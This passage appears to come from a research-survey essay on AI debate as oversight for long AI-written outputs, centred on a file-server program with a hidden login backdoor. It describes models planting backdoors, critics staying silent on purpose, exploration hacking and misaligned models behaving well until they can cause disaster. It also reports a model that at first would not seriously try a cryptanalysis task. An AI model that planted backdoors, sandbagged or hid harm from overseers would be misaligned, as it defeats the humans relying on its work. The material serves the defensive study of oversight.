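2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. This fraction stays small while the company uses the agent, because debate training continues throughout.
4. The agent can't cause a disaster with so few errors.

The first part requires evidence that the model isn't exploration hacking, which the researchers did not know how to obtain. The second requires human judgements without large systematic errors, and a form of debate that neither side can win with a false argument too complicated to refute. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the overall argument was not strong with the techniques available at the time.

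The fourth part limits the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. A setting is defined as low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training.

They assume the agent uses every error to cause as much harm as possible. They then argue that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent can't fit that many into one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being bad, so that five are bad on average. If sabotage requires 20 bad actions, its chance of success is less than one in a million, but if one is enough, the chance is over 99%.

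Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to spread sabotage over several runs. The company would also hold several debates and use the finished paper only if it passed all of them.

### A backdoor has to slip through only once

For the file server, Z is one. Anyone who knows the user name can copy every file on the first day, and retraining the model afterwards won't undo that. Buhl and colleagues say the third and fourth parts of their argument fail in such high-stakes settings. Training during use can correct a model after a harmless mistake, but a misaligned model could behave well until it had a chance to do something disastrous.

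Training may not count an unreported backdoor as a mistake. In the earlier example, a silent critic gets 0.125 and the defender gets 0.875 whether or not the program has a backdoor. Unless somebody finds the backdoor later, training rewards the defender as if it had written a safe program.

Even a very good critic leaves a considerable risk when the stakes are this high. If it exposes 99% of backdoors and a company checks 100 programs that each contain one, the chance that at least one backdoor gets through is about 63%. A second debate on each program would cut the miss rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 if the two critics failed independently, but two copies of a model that stays silent on purpose would both miss the same backdoors.

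Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways their argument might extend to high-stakes settings. Developers could hold debates about actions the model is considering, before it takes any of them. Human judges may also make fewer errors when the potential harm is more severe, so the harms they miss would tend to be minor. The researchers are far from confident that either idea would be enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a system after developers have built it. In established safety engineering, a safety case guides efforts to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For example, developers could design the file server so that no single account can open every file, which would limit the damage from a backdoor the critic failed to report.

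## Finding the harmful section

A critic with every incentive to report harm still has to find it. In the file server, the critic has to find the twelve harmful lines among 40,000, while the judge only has to read the lines the critic points to. Debate depends on harmful sections being easier to check than to find.

The difference is so large because a claim of safety covers all q sections of the program:

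section 1 is safe AND section 2 is safe AND … AND section q is safe.

One harmful section makes the claim false, however good the others are.

### Checking at random

A judge without a critic could check a random sample. If one of 1,000 sections is harmful, checking 50 gives only a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require checking 950. A reviewer who spent ten hours on random 200-line blocks of the file server would cover ten of its 200 blocks, which also gives a 5% chance of reaching the backdoor.

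Sampling works much better when problems are common. If 100 of the 1,000 sections were harmful, 50 random checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A company can therefore use sampling to learn whether an AI's work is generally careless, but sampling offers little protection against a saboteur who needs only one backdoor.

### How well a lie can hide

Random checks can expose a lie in some kinds of argument. Li and colleagues used this fact to design a debate protocol for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the flaw. Their critic only has to understand how the parts of the argument support the conclusion, and doesn't have to know which part is false.

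In one example, a defender claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 support the assumption. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding a paper that doesn't support the assumption. Ten such picks would expose the lie about 94% of the time.

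If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false report is enough to change the result. The critic may then have to check all 50.

Li and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. In plain terms, it describes how well a lie can hide: the critic's chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ. The exact definition starts with sensitive blocks. A sensitive block is any set of parts that would change the conclusion if the defender were wrong about all of them. The critic then does three things:

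1. It gives each part a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.
2. It makes the total of all the weights as small as possible. This total is ρ.
3. It picks a part at random, with a probability equal to the part's weight divided by ρ.

If the conclusion is false, the parts the defender got wrong form a sensitive block. Their combined weight is at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

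The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance, and a defender whose argument exceeds it loses immediately. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule when every step depends on fuzzy human judgement, because an argument that fails after a single misjudgement deserves suspicion.

### Why a claim of safety is the worst case

Li and colleagues point out that ρ equals n when a conclusion requires all n parts to be true. The following derivation applies their definition to a long output with q sections:

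1. The defender claims that all q sections are safe.
2. One harmful section would make this claim false, so each section is a sensitive block by itself.
3. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, so each section needs a weight of at least 1.
4. The smallest possible total is therefore q, which means that ρ = q.
5. If exactly one section is harmful, the critic picks it with a probability of 1/q.

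With 1,000 sections, the critic would need about 3,000 independent picks to have a 95% chance of finding the harmful one, because it would often pick the same section more than once. Reading all 1,000 in order would be better, so the protocol saves no work over exhaustive search when the critic can't recognise harm itself.

Repeatedly dividing the output into halves finds the harmful section quickly only if the critic knows which half contains it at each step. With 1,024 sections, a critic that doesn't know would have to guess the correct half ten times in a row, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

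Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can avoid needing this many human judgements if the only way to learn about a section is to ask for a judgement on it. To be right at least 95% of the time, both when the output is safe and when it isn't, a checker would need at least 900 judgements for an output with 1,000 sections.

The limit on ρ causes another problem. If it were below q, a defender with a perfectly safe program would lose because its claim would count as too sensitive. The rule makes sense for a research argument, but it would reject almost any long program.

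Programs would be easier to check if no single section could do serious damage. In an example from Buhl and colleagues' safety case, sabotage required 20 bad actions. If an attack on the program likewise required at least 20 harmful sections out of 1,000, every sensitive block would contain at least 20 sections. The same derivation would give a ρ of 50, and each randomly picked section would have at least a 2% chance of being harmful. This assumes that the judge could recognise each of the 20 sections as harmful on its own.

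### Letting the critic do the reading

A critic that can recognise harm still has to search the whole output, but the judge doesn't. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of an AI model that drafts a law or a contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be correct, but paying experts to read each draft in full would be far too expensive.

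In the simplest version of their protocol, the judge checks only the location the critic names, as in the gate-by-gate debate described earlier. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, so a person would see the same small number of sentences from a ten-page contract as from a 1,000-page one.

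To find the mistake, the critic has to predict what a person would say about each clause of the contract. The proofs assume that the debaters make these predictions accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

Even a low error rate can produce many false suspects in a long output. Suppose a critic recognises a harmful section 90% of the time and wrongly suspects 1% of harmless ones. In an output with 1,000 sections, one of them harmful, it would suspect about ten harmless sections. If it then chose one of its suspects at random, it would name the harmful section only about 9% of the time. It would have to examine the suspects more closely and rank them before accusing one.

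People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which the defender has to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For each study, the defender estimates how likely a person is to see such a flaw. If the estimate is 75% and the critic objects, the judge asks a group of people, and the defender wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

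This version needs few human judgements only if small changes in the individual judgements can't add up to a large change in the result. A contract that one bad clause can ruin doesn't meet this condition. If each of 1,000 clauses has an independent 0.1% chance of seeming faulty to a reader, the chance that at least one seems faulty is about 63%. The guarantee of a fixed number of judgements is therefore much stronger when mistakes are clearly defined than when reasonable people disagree about what counts as one.

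### Knowing that something is wrong

Experiments on critics began with much shorter texts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to criticise summaries. They expected the critiques to help people because confirming an error is easier than finding one. One of their simpler tasks was to put a list of words in alphabetical order. If a critique points out that "evolve" is listed before "estimate", a reader can confirm the mistake without reading the rest of the list.

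In the main experiment, people summarised passages of up to about 2,900 words and deliberately put a hard-to-detect flaw in each summary. Other people then looked for problems, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. They found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The critiques did not make them much more gullible, since 71% of the criticisms they submitted were valid, compared with 73% without help.

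Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Their results suggested that models could detect flaws that they did not put into words. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink. These models are long outdated, but the distinction still matters because a critic in a debate can't win by saying only that something about the program seems wrong.

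Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, explain how debate could make this worse. Suppose a debater must predict the next word in an unfinished document. It may recognise the best answer from statistical patterns it can't describe. If another word is easier to defend, training may teach it to choose that word instead. A critic that recognises a backdoor in this way might instead report an ordinary bug it can explain.

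### Naming the right error

A critic may also correctly judge that an output is harmful but point to the wrong section. The company might then repair a harmless section and leave the backdoor in place, or the critic might lose the debate, as Alice would if she named the wrong lemma.

Most earlier experiments measured only whether judges reached the correct verdict. With the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, researchers can test whether a critic has found the true error, because experts marked the errors in each flawed answer. In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested whether eight AI models could first tell if an answer was flawed and then identify the error the experts had marked.

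The table shows the best result on each task, which did not always come from the same model. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed flaws and false alarms, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages.

| Material | Spotting flawed work, best model (F1) | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
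| Answers to difficult science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not tested | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences in answers about surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Some models were much better at spotting flawed answers than at naming what was wrong with them. On science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the first task but worse at the second. A developer who tested critics only on their verdicts could easily choose one that is worse at identifying flaws.

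The hardest material was arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a flaw is easier to find when it leads to a wrong final answer. A backdoored file server resembles the harder case, because it works correctly for everyone who doesn't enter the special user name.

The results are limited evidence about critics. Another AI model decided whether each answer matched the experts' explanation, and people sometimes disagreed about the error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably do better. The texts were also short, with the answers about surgery averaging about 11 sentences, so the models did not have to search through thousands of harmless sections.

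### Clues that narrow the search

A critic can sometimes find the harmful section by comparing the output with a trusted version. For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues also gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one. It then agreed with the experts about the first error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model that saw only the flawed solution.

Software often has an earlier version to compare against. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, a tool that looks for backdoors in the changes between releases. In tests on PHP, a programming language used for websites, the changes averaged more than 2.1 million lines, and LILY reduced them to an 11-line report for a person to review. According to the paper, every such report highlighted code that revealed the backdoor. A critic couldn't use this shortcut on an entirely new AI-written program, because it has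 no earlier release.

A description of the symptoms can also direct the search. *CuraLoc* (2026) presents a system that finds the function responsible for a known software problem. Using GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, the system named the right function first in 59.3% of 454 tasks. On a set of 274 tasks, its accuracy was 83.8% when it could name five functions. It summarizes the code to help it decide what to inspect, and it used about a tenth as many tokens as a competing system. It would have less evidence for locating a backdoor, because nobody has noticed a symptom and an innocent-looking function may get an innocent-looking summary.

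### Searching for backdoors without help

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how well AI models detect backdoors written by other models. Their Backdoor Code game has two players, named Houdini and the Guard. It starts with one of 225 short Python programs that solve competition problems:

1. Houdini proposes five ideas for a backdoor and chooses the most promising.
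2. It changes the program so that one particular input produces a wrong result.
3. It supplies this input, which is the trigger.
4. The researchers check that the program still passes its ordinary tests and that the trigger works.
5. They remove all comments and ask the Guard five times whether the program has a backdoor. The majority answer counts.

Houdini gets up to five attempts to make a working backdoor. It loses if they all fail or if the Guard reports that the program has a backdoor. The Guard doesn't have to name a location, and a Guard that called every program suspicious would never lose.

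Even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. Stronger models had an advantage because they produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well weaker models could oversee much stronger ones. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten times out of eleven. They also rated each model separately on how well it played each role in each game.

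Their estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain had an estimated success rate of 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 51.7% in a debate game.

These figures are limited evidence about debate. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a judge chose between them, so a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. No debater searched a program for a backdoor. The models' ratings also spanned only 274 points, so both estimates extend a trend beyond any pair of models that played.

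Backdoor Code shows what happens when the weaker model has to search alone. In a debate, a critic about as strong as the defender would do the searching, and the weaker judge would only check what the critic found. The game doesn't measure how well such a critic would do on a long program. Engels and colleagues note that their backdoors were often obvious to people, since they only had to pass automated tests. Each backdoor was also confined to one short program, whereas real attacks can involve several files and subtle interactions between them.

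### Flaws that experts had missed

By 2026, AI models could find flaws that specialists had overlooked. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found the weakness, developed an attack and tested it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

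Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but nobody had shown that an attacker could find such a symmetry. Two copies of Mythos investigated the idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible while the other worked out how to use it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from consideration as a standard.

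When a model finds a striking flaw, we still don't know how many others it would miss. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people fully identified 17% of planted research flaws and the best model 32%.

How hard a critic searches can also depend on what it expects to find. Anthropic asked Mythos to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of AES, one of the most widely used encryption methods. At first, the model would not seriously try, replying that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied method. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found a way to speed up an attack by 200 to 800 times on a version with seven rounds of encryption instead of the usual ten. A critic that assumes a program is safe could give up just as early.

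The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack because the researchers could run it on a computer. The AES attack would require far too much data for anyone to carry out, so they had to check the reasoning instead. Mythos took a week to find and develop it. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

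## Whether the judge recognises harm once shown it

A critic can find the twelve backdoor lines among the file server's 40,000 and still lose, if the judge looks at them and sees ordinary login code. At this point debate depends on the recognition assumption, that a judge shown a harmful excerpt with an explanation can tell that it is harmful. Testing the assumption takes two numbers:

- a is the share of harmful excerpts that the judge condemns after hearing both the accusation and the defence.
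- b is the share of harmless excerpts that the judge condemns after a critic has accused them and the defender has replied.

The assumption holds for a given judge and kind of harm if a is close to 100% and b is close to zero. It might hold for a judge on backdoors but not on chemistry.

### Why one rate is not enough

If the critic finds and shows 80% of harmful sections and the judge recognises 90% of those, the debate exposes 72% of them. A judge who labelled everything harmful would seem to do better, because the debate would then expose the full 80%.

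The trouble with that judge appears only in b. Suppose a company checks 1,000 programs, of which 50 contain a backdoor. The critic shows the judge 40 of the backdoors and also accuses harmless code in 200 of the clean programs. A judge with an a of 90% and a b of 10% condemns 36 backdoored programs and 20 clean ones, so a condemned program really has a backdoor 64% of the time. The judge who condemns everything is right 17% of the time, which is no better than taking the critic's word. In general,

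odds of harm after a condemnation = odds of harm after an accusation × a/b.

Here the odds rise from 1:5 to 9:5. If a equals b, the verdict adds no information, whether the judge condemns everything, condemns nothing or tosses a coin. The more often critics accuse harmless code, the lower b has to be.

The gap between the rates also matters in training. If the judge believes every accusation, the critic's reward won't train it to distinguish backdoors from harmless code.

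### Programs and puzzles with known answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured something close to these rates. A proposer, in the defender's role, answers a problem. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct.

The researchers used 976 competition programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer must match the right grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem and answer, so nobody had to search a long output or choose an excerpt from it.

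The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for an answer without a critic. In the earlier reading experiments, consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. Here the proposer always chose the answer it defended.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 combines precision (P), the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are right, with recall (R), the share of wrong answers that the judge catches:

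F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for wrong answers and for correct answers. If three-quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 75% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 43 out of 100 because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in points of macro-F1. The rejection rates, calculated from the published error counts, are approximate because the debate and consultancy runs did not always cover the same answers.

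| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Wrong answers rejected, consultancy → debate | Correct answers rejected, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 39% → 67% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 51% → 78% | 1% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 30% → 53% | 4% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 58% → 58% | 7% → 5% |
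| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 62% → 57% | 16% → 12% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points in each of the last two.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, which is a common fault in AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that its three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

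The rejection rates aren't quite a and b, because they include answers that the critic approved. In the first pairing, the critic objected to 73% of the wrong answers and the judge rejected 67%. The judge therefore recognised at most 92% of the flaws the critic pointed out, and fewer if it rejected some wrong answers that the critic had approved.

If we measured only how often Claude Opus 4.5 rejected wrong answers, debate would appear to have made it a slightly worse judge. It rejected 59% of them when it saw only the proposer's answer, with no arguments, and 53% in the debates. But without the arguments it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, compared with 1% in the debates.

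### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says.

In the first pairing, the unaided judge rejected 36% of the wrong answers, about half as many as the critic. With gpt-oss, the unaided judge rejected 60% and the critic only 47%, so listening to the critic could hardly help. The models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone wasn't enough to make the critic useful.

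The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts in full debates, the three judges that benefited from debate had done their own checking at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, this judge tended to summarise the critic's statement as if it were testimony. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, so the size of this drop is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

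Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one programming problem where both conditions held. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples that came with the problem and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of three. The program should have rejected this total, because the minimum for three nodes is five, but it didn't. The judge changed its verdict without having to solve the original problem.

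In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1, and running it once on that input would have shown the error. But the judge wrote out a table of test cases that relied on a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Telling a judge to be suspicious does not reliably help. In the coding experiments, the researchers originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program itself. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that the previous line of code prevented. When the researchers removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider the lower figure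 more reliable. Removing the instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse.

A stronger judge also gained less from debate. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller judge under the original instructions, debate's advantage fell to 3.3 points, because the new judge did much better than the smaller one without a critic but about the same in debates.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a better critic from the effect of a judge who checks. In the three successful pairings, the judges came within three points of their critics' own scores, which shows that they could use a good critic. There is little evidence on whether they could resist a bad one, since these critics were free to agree with the proposer and nobody had trained them to win. A critic trained to persuade the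 judge might raise b considerably.

### When a reply helps

Most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the later speeches, the scores of the three successful pairings did not change measurably, and the judges gave the same verdict on 94–99% of the answers. For labelling finished answers of this kind, one independent critique worked as well as a full debate and used less compute.

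An older study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), likewise found that cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect. It tested AI debaters and judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension.

Debate beat consultancy throughout that study, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on what the judge could see. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate did better, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage. Judges who read the article themselves did best of all, but having the judge read all of a 40,000-line program is usually impractical.

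Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but doubted right ones somewhat more. The study's models are long outdated, but this is the trade-off between a and b.

The defender's replies to the critic may matter more in training. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, allowing a reply helped more when the researchers weakened the judge. Training under the weakened judge with a reply produced solutions nearly as accurate as training under the normal judge without one.

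Another reason to keep replies for long outputs is that a judge who sees only twelve lines may need the defender's reply to learn what the surrounding code does. Elasky and colleagues' judges already had the whole answer, so a reply could add arguments but no new code.

### Judges who already trust the answer

Human judges usually have expectations before they read an excerpt. If an AI system has written a hundred good programs, its overseers will expect the next one to be good too. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, could then lower *a* by making harmful code look acceptable.

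In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave their initial view, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

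Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the model. Their final answers were right on about 74% of the questions, while copying GPT-4 would have given 75%.

Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 suggested to help them check its answer. These made no significant difference overall. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

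These people had no critic. A critic that names the contradicting evidence should help with this problem, and there is some evidence that it does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured what people believed before they read anything. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

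AI judges can be harder to correct than human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either true or false beliefs about a topic. After reading a debate, the copies with false beliefs fell from 13% accuracy to 8%, while those with true beliefs improved slightly. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, but GPT-4o and two Gemini models improved from both starting points. But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about COVID-19, AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Researchers therefore need to test whether a person or a model is the better judge for the task at hand.

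How an argument sounds can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. Overall, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so tricks that hadn't been selected this way might have a smaller effect.

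Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier.

Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may look for such evidence anyway, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that directing people towards it would raise their accuracy. Still, the difference is a reason to have critics support an accusation with something the judge can test.

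### Measuring a judge before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate on a new kind of task. Developers would take a small set of answers whose correctness they know, measure whether the critic beats the unaided judge, and read some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

For long outputs, the set should contain excerpts known to be harmful and harmless excerpts paired with plausible accusations. With 100 harmful excerpts, a judge whose true a is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96%. A low b is harder to confirm, because a judge who wrongly condemns 3% of accused harmless excerpts still has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them.

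### How harm can escape a judge who looks at it

The judge may lack the expertise to see the danger, as with the two waste liquids in the adhesive plan.

Sometimes the excerpt leaves out the context that makes it dangerous. A line that calls a function named "check_session" looks harmless until someone shows that the function, defined thousands of lines away, approves everybody. Including that definition in the excerpt solves the problem only if a debater knows the function matters.

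In other cases the judge understands the code but not what its owner wanted. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found flaws in the instructions or tests of 57% of them. One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. A critic could truthfully say that a sensible program would fail the test. The judge would need to know whether the task's author meant nine days or ten.

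The excerpt may also not contain the harm, which can come from a missing check or from a combination of pieces that are each harmless alone. A judge can't make up for this by becoming more suspicious. If a harmful piece looks the same as hundreds of harmless ones, a judge who condemns it will condemn them too, so b rises along with a.

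## Backdoors in long code

A judge who can't follow twelve lines of login code can still have someone run the program to see whether those lines let a stranger in. This makes code easier to debate than a plan or a document, as long as the critic can supply a test to run.

### The file server debate

In the file server example, the critic has read all 40,000 lines and the judge has read none. The debate might go like this:

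1. The critic accuses lines 31,204 to 31,215 and supplies the trigger, the user name that opens the server without a password.
2. Software shows the judge the twelve lines, copied from the stored program.
3. A technician starts the program on an isolated computer and enters the name with no password. The server lists every file.
4. The defender replies that the lines are an optimisation, which saves the server from looking up an account that people use often.
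5. The critic asks for the same test on a copy of the program without the twelve lines.

By the end, the technician has tried four logins:

| Program | User name | Password | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered | An employee's | Wrong | Refused |
| As delivered | The trigger | None | Admitted |
| Twelve lines removed | The trigger | None | Refused |
| Twelve lines removed | An employee's | Correct | Admitted |

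The server rejects the employee's name with a wrong password, so it isn't letting everybody in because of some other fault. Removing the lines the critic named stops the trigger from working, which shows that the break-in depends on those lines. The employee can still log in after the removal, so it didn't simply break the login page.

The critic shouldn't prepare the test computer, because it could add an account that needs no password. Every run should start from the stored program and the same list of accounts, and the defender should be able to inspect the settings beforehand.

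### Why a run is better evidence than an argument

If the debaters only argue about what the lines mean, the judge has to understand code or decide whom to believe. One of Elasky and colleagues' judges worked through a faulty program by hand, made a mistake, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A judge needs no programming knowledge to watch a stranger's login succeed, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Harmless code won't let a stranger log in however well the critic argues, so a judge who insists on a test run should rarely condemn it.

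Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) used a similar standard to test how well AI models find logic bugs, which it defines as conflicts between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A backdoor is similar, since the file server keeps running normally while it admits an intruder.

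Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave each model the unrepaired code for 21 known bugs. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. It got credit for a bug if an input made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently, so nobody had to grade its explanation. In a debate, a computer could likewise try all the critic's inputs and show the judge only one that works.

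Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the code without further help, and 20 when it was also told which rule the program was supposed to follow. A company could therefore help its critic a great deal by writing down what the program must never do, such as open a file for someone without a valid password.

The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs from the code alone, but it may have remembered some of them. Without seeing any code, recent models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs that developers had disclosed by the end of 2024. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

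A failed run is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the critic may have misread one letter of the user name or overlooked a second condition that the backdoor needs. Testing also can't replace the critic, who can read the name in the code. There are about 209 billion possible names of eight lowercase letters, and a computer trying 1,000 a second would need more than six years to get through them.

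### "It's only an optimisation"

Once the judge has seen the trigger work, the defender can't deny what the lines do, so its best reply is to claim they have an innocent purpose. A weak judge accepted such replies in a small 2025 test by Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes, in which nobody could run the code. Debate caught fewer backdoors in that test than a model that inspected each program without debating.

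But the judge can test the claim that the twelve lines are an optimisation. An optimisation should make the program faster without changing its results. The four logins have already shown that the lines change who gets in, and a gain in speed would not explain that. The technician could also time 10,000 ordinary logins with and without the lines to see whether they save any time.

Some real optimisations change results slightly, for instance by rounding numbers. A defender that relies on this should have to say which results change and by how much. The critic can then look for an input where the result changes by more than the defender admitted.

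The defender might instead call the lines an honest mistake, perhaps a shortcut that a programmer added during development and forgot to remove. In doing so, the defender concedes that the server lets strangers in and disputes only how the lines got there.

### Harm without proof of intent

The judge needs to decide only whether the lines are harmful, not whether somebody meant them to be. The verdict determines whether the company uses the program, and an intruder can copy the same files whether the backdoor was sabotage or an accident. The repair is also the same.

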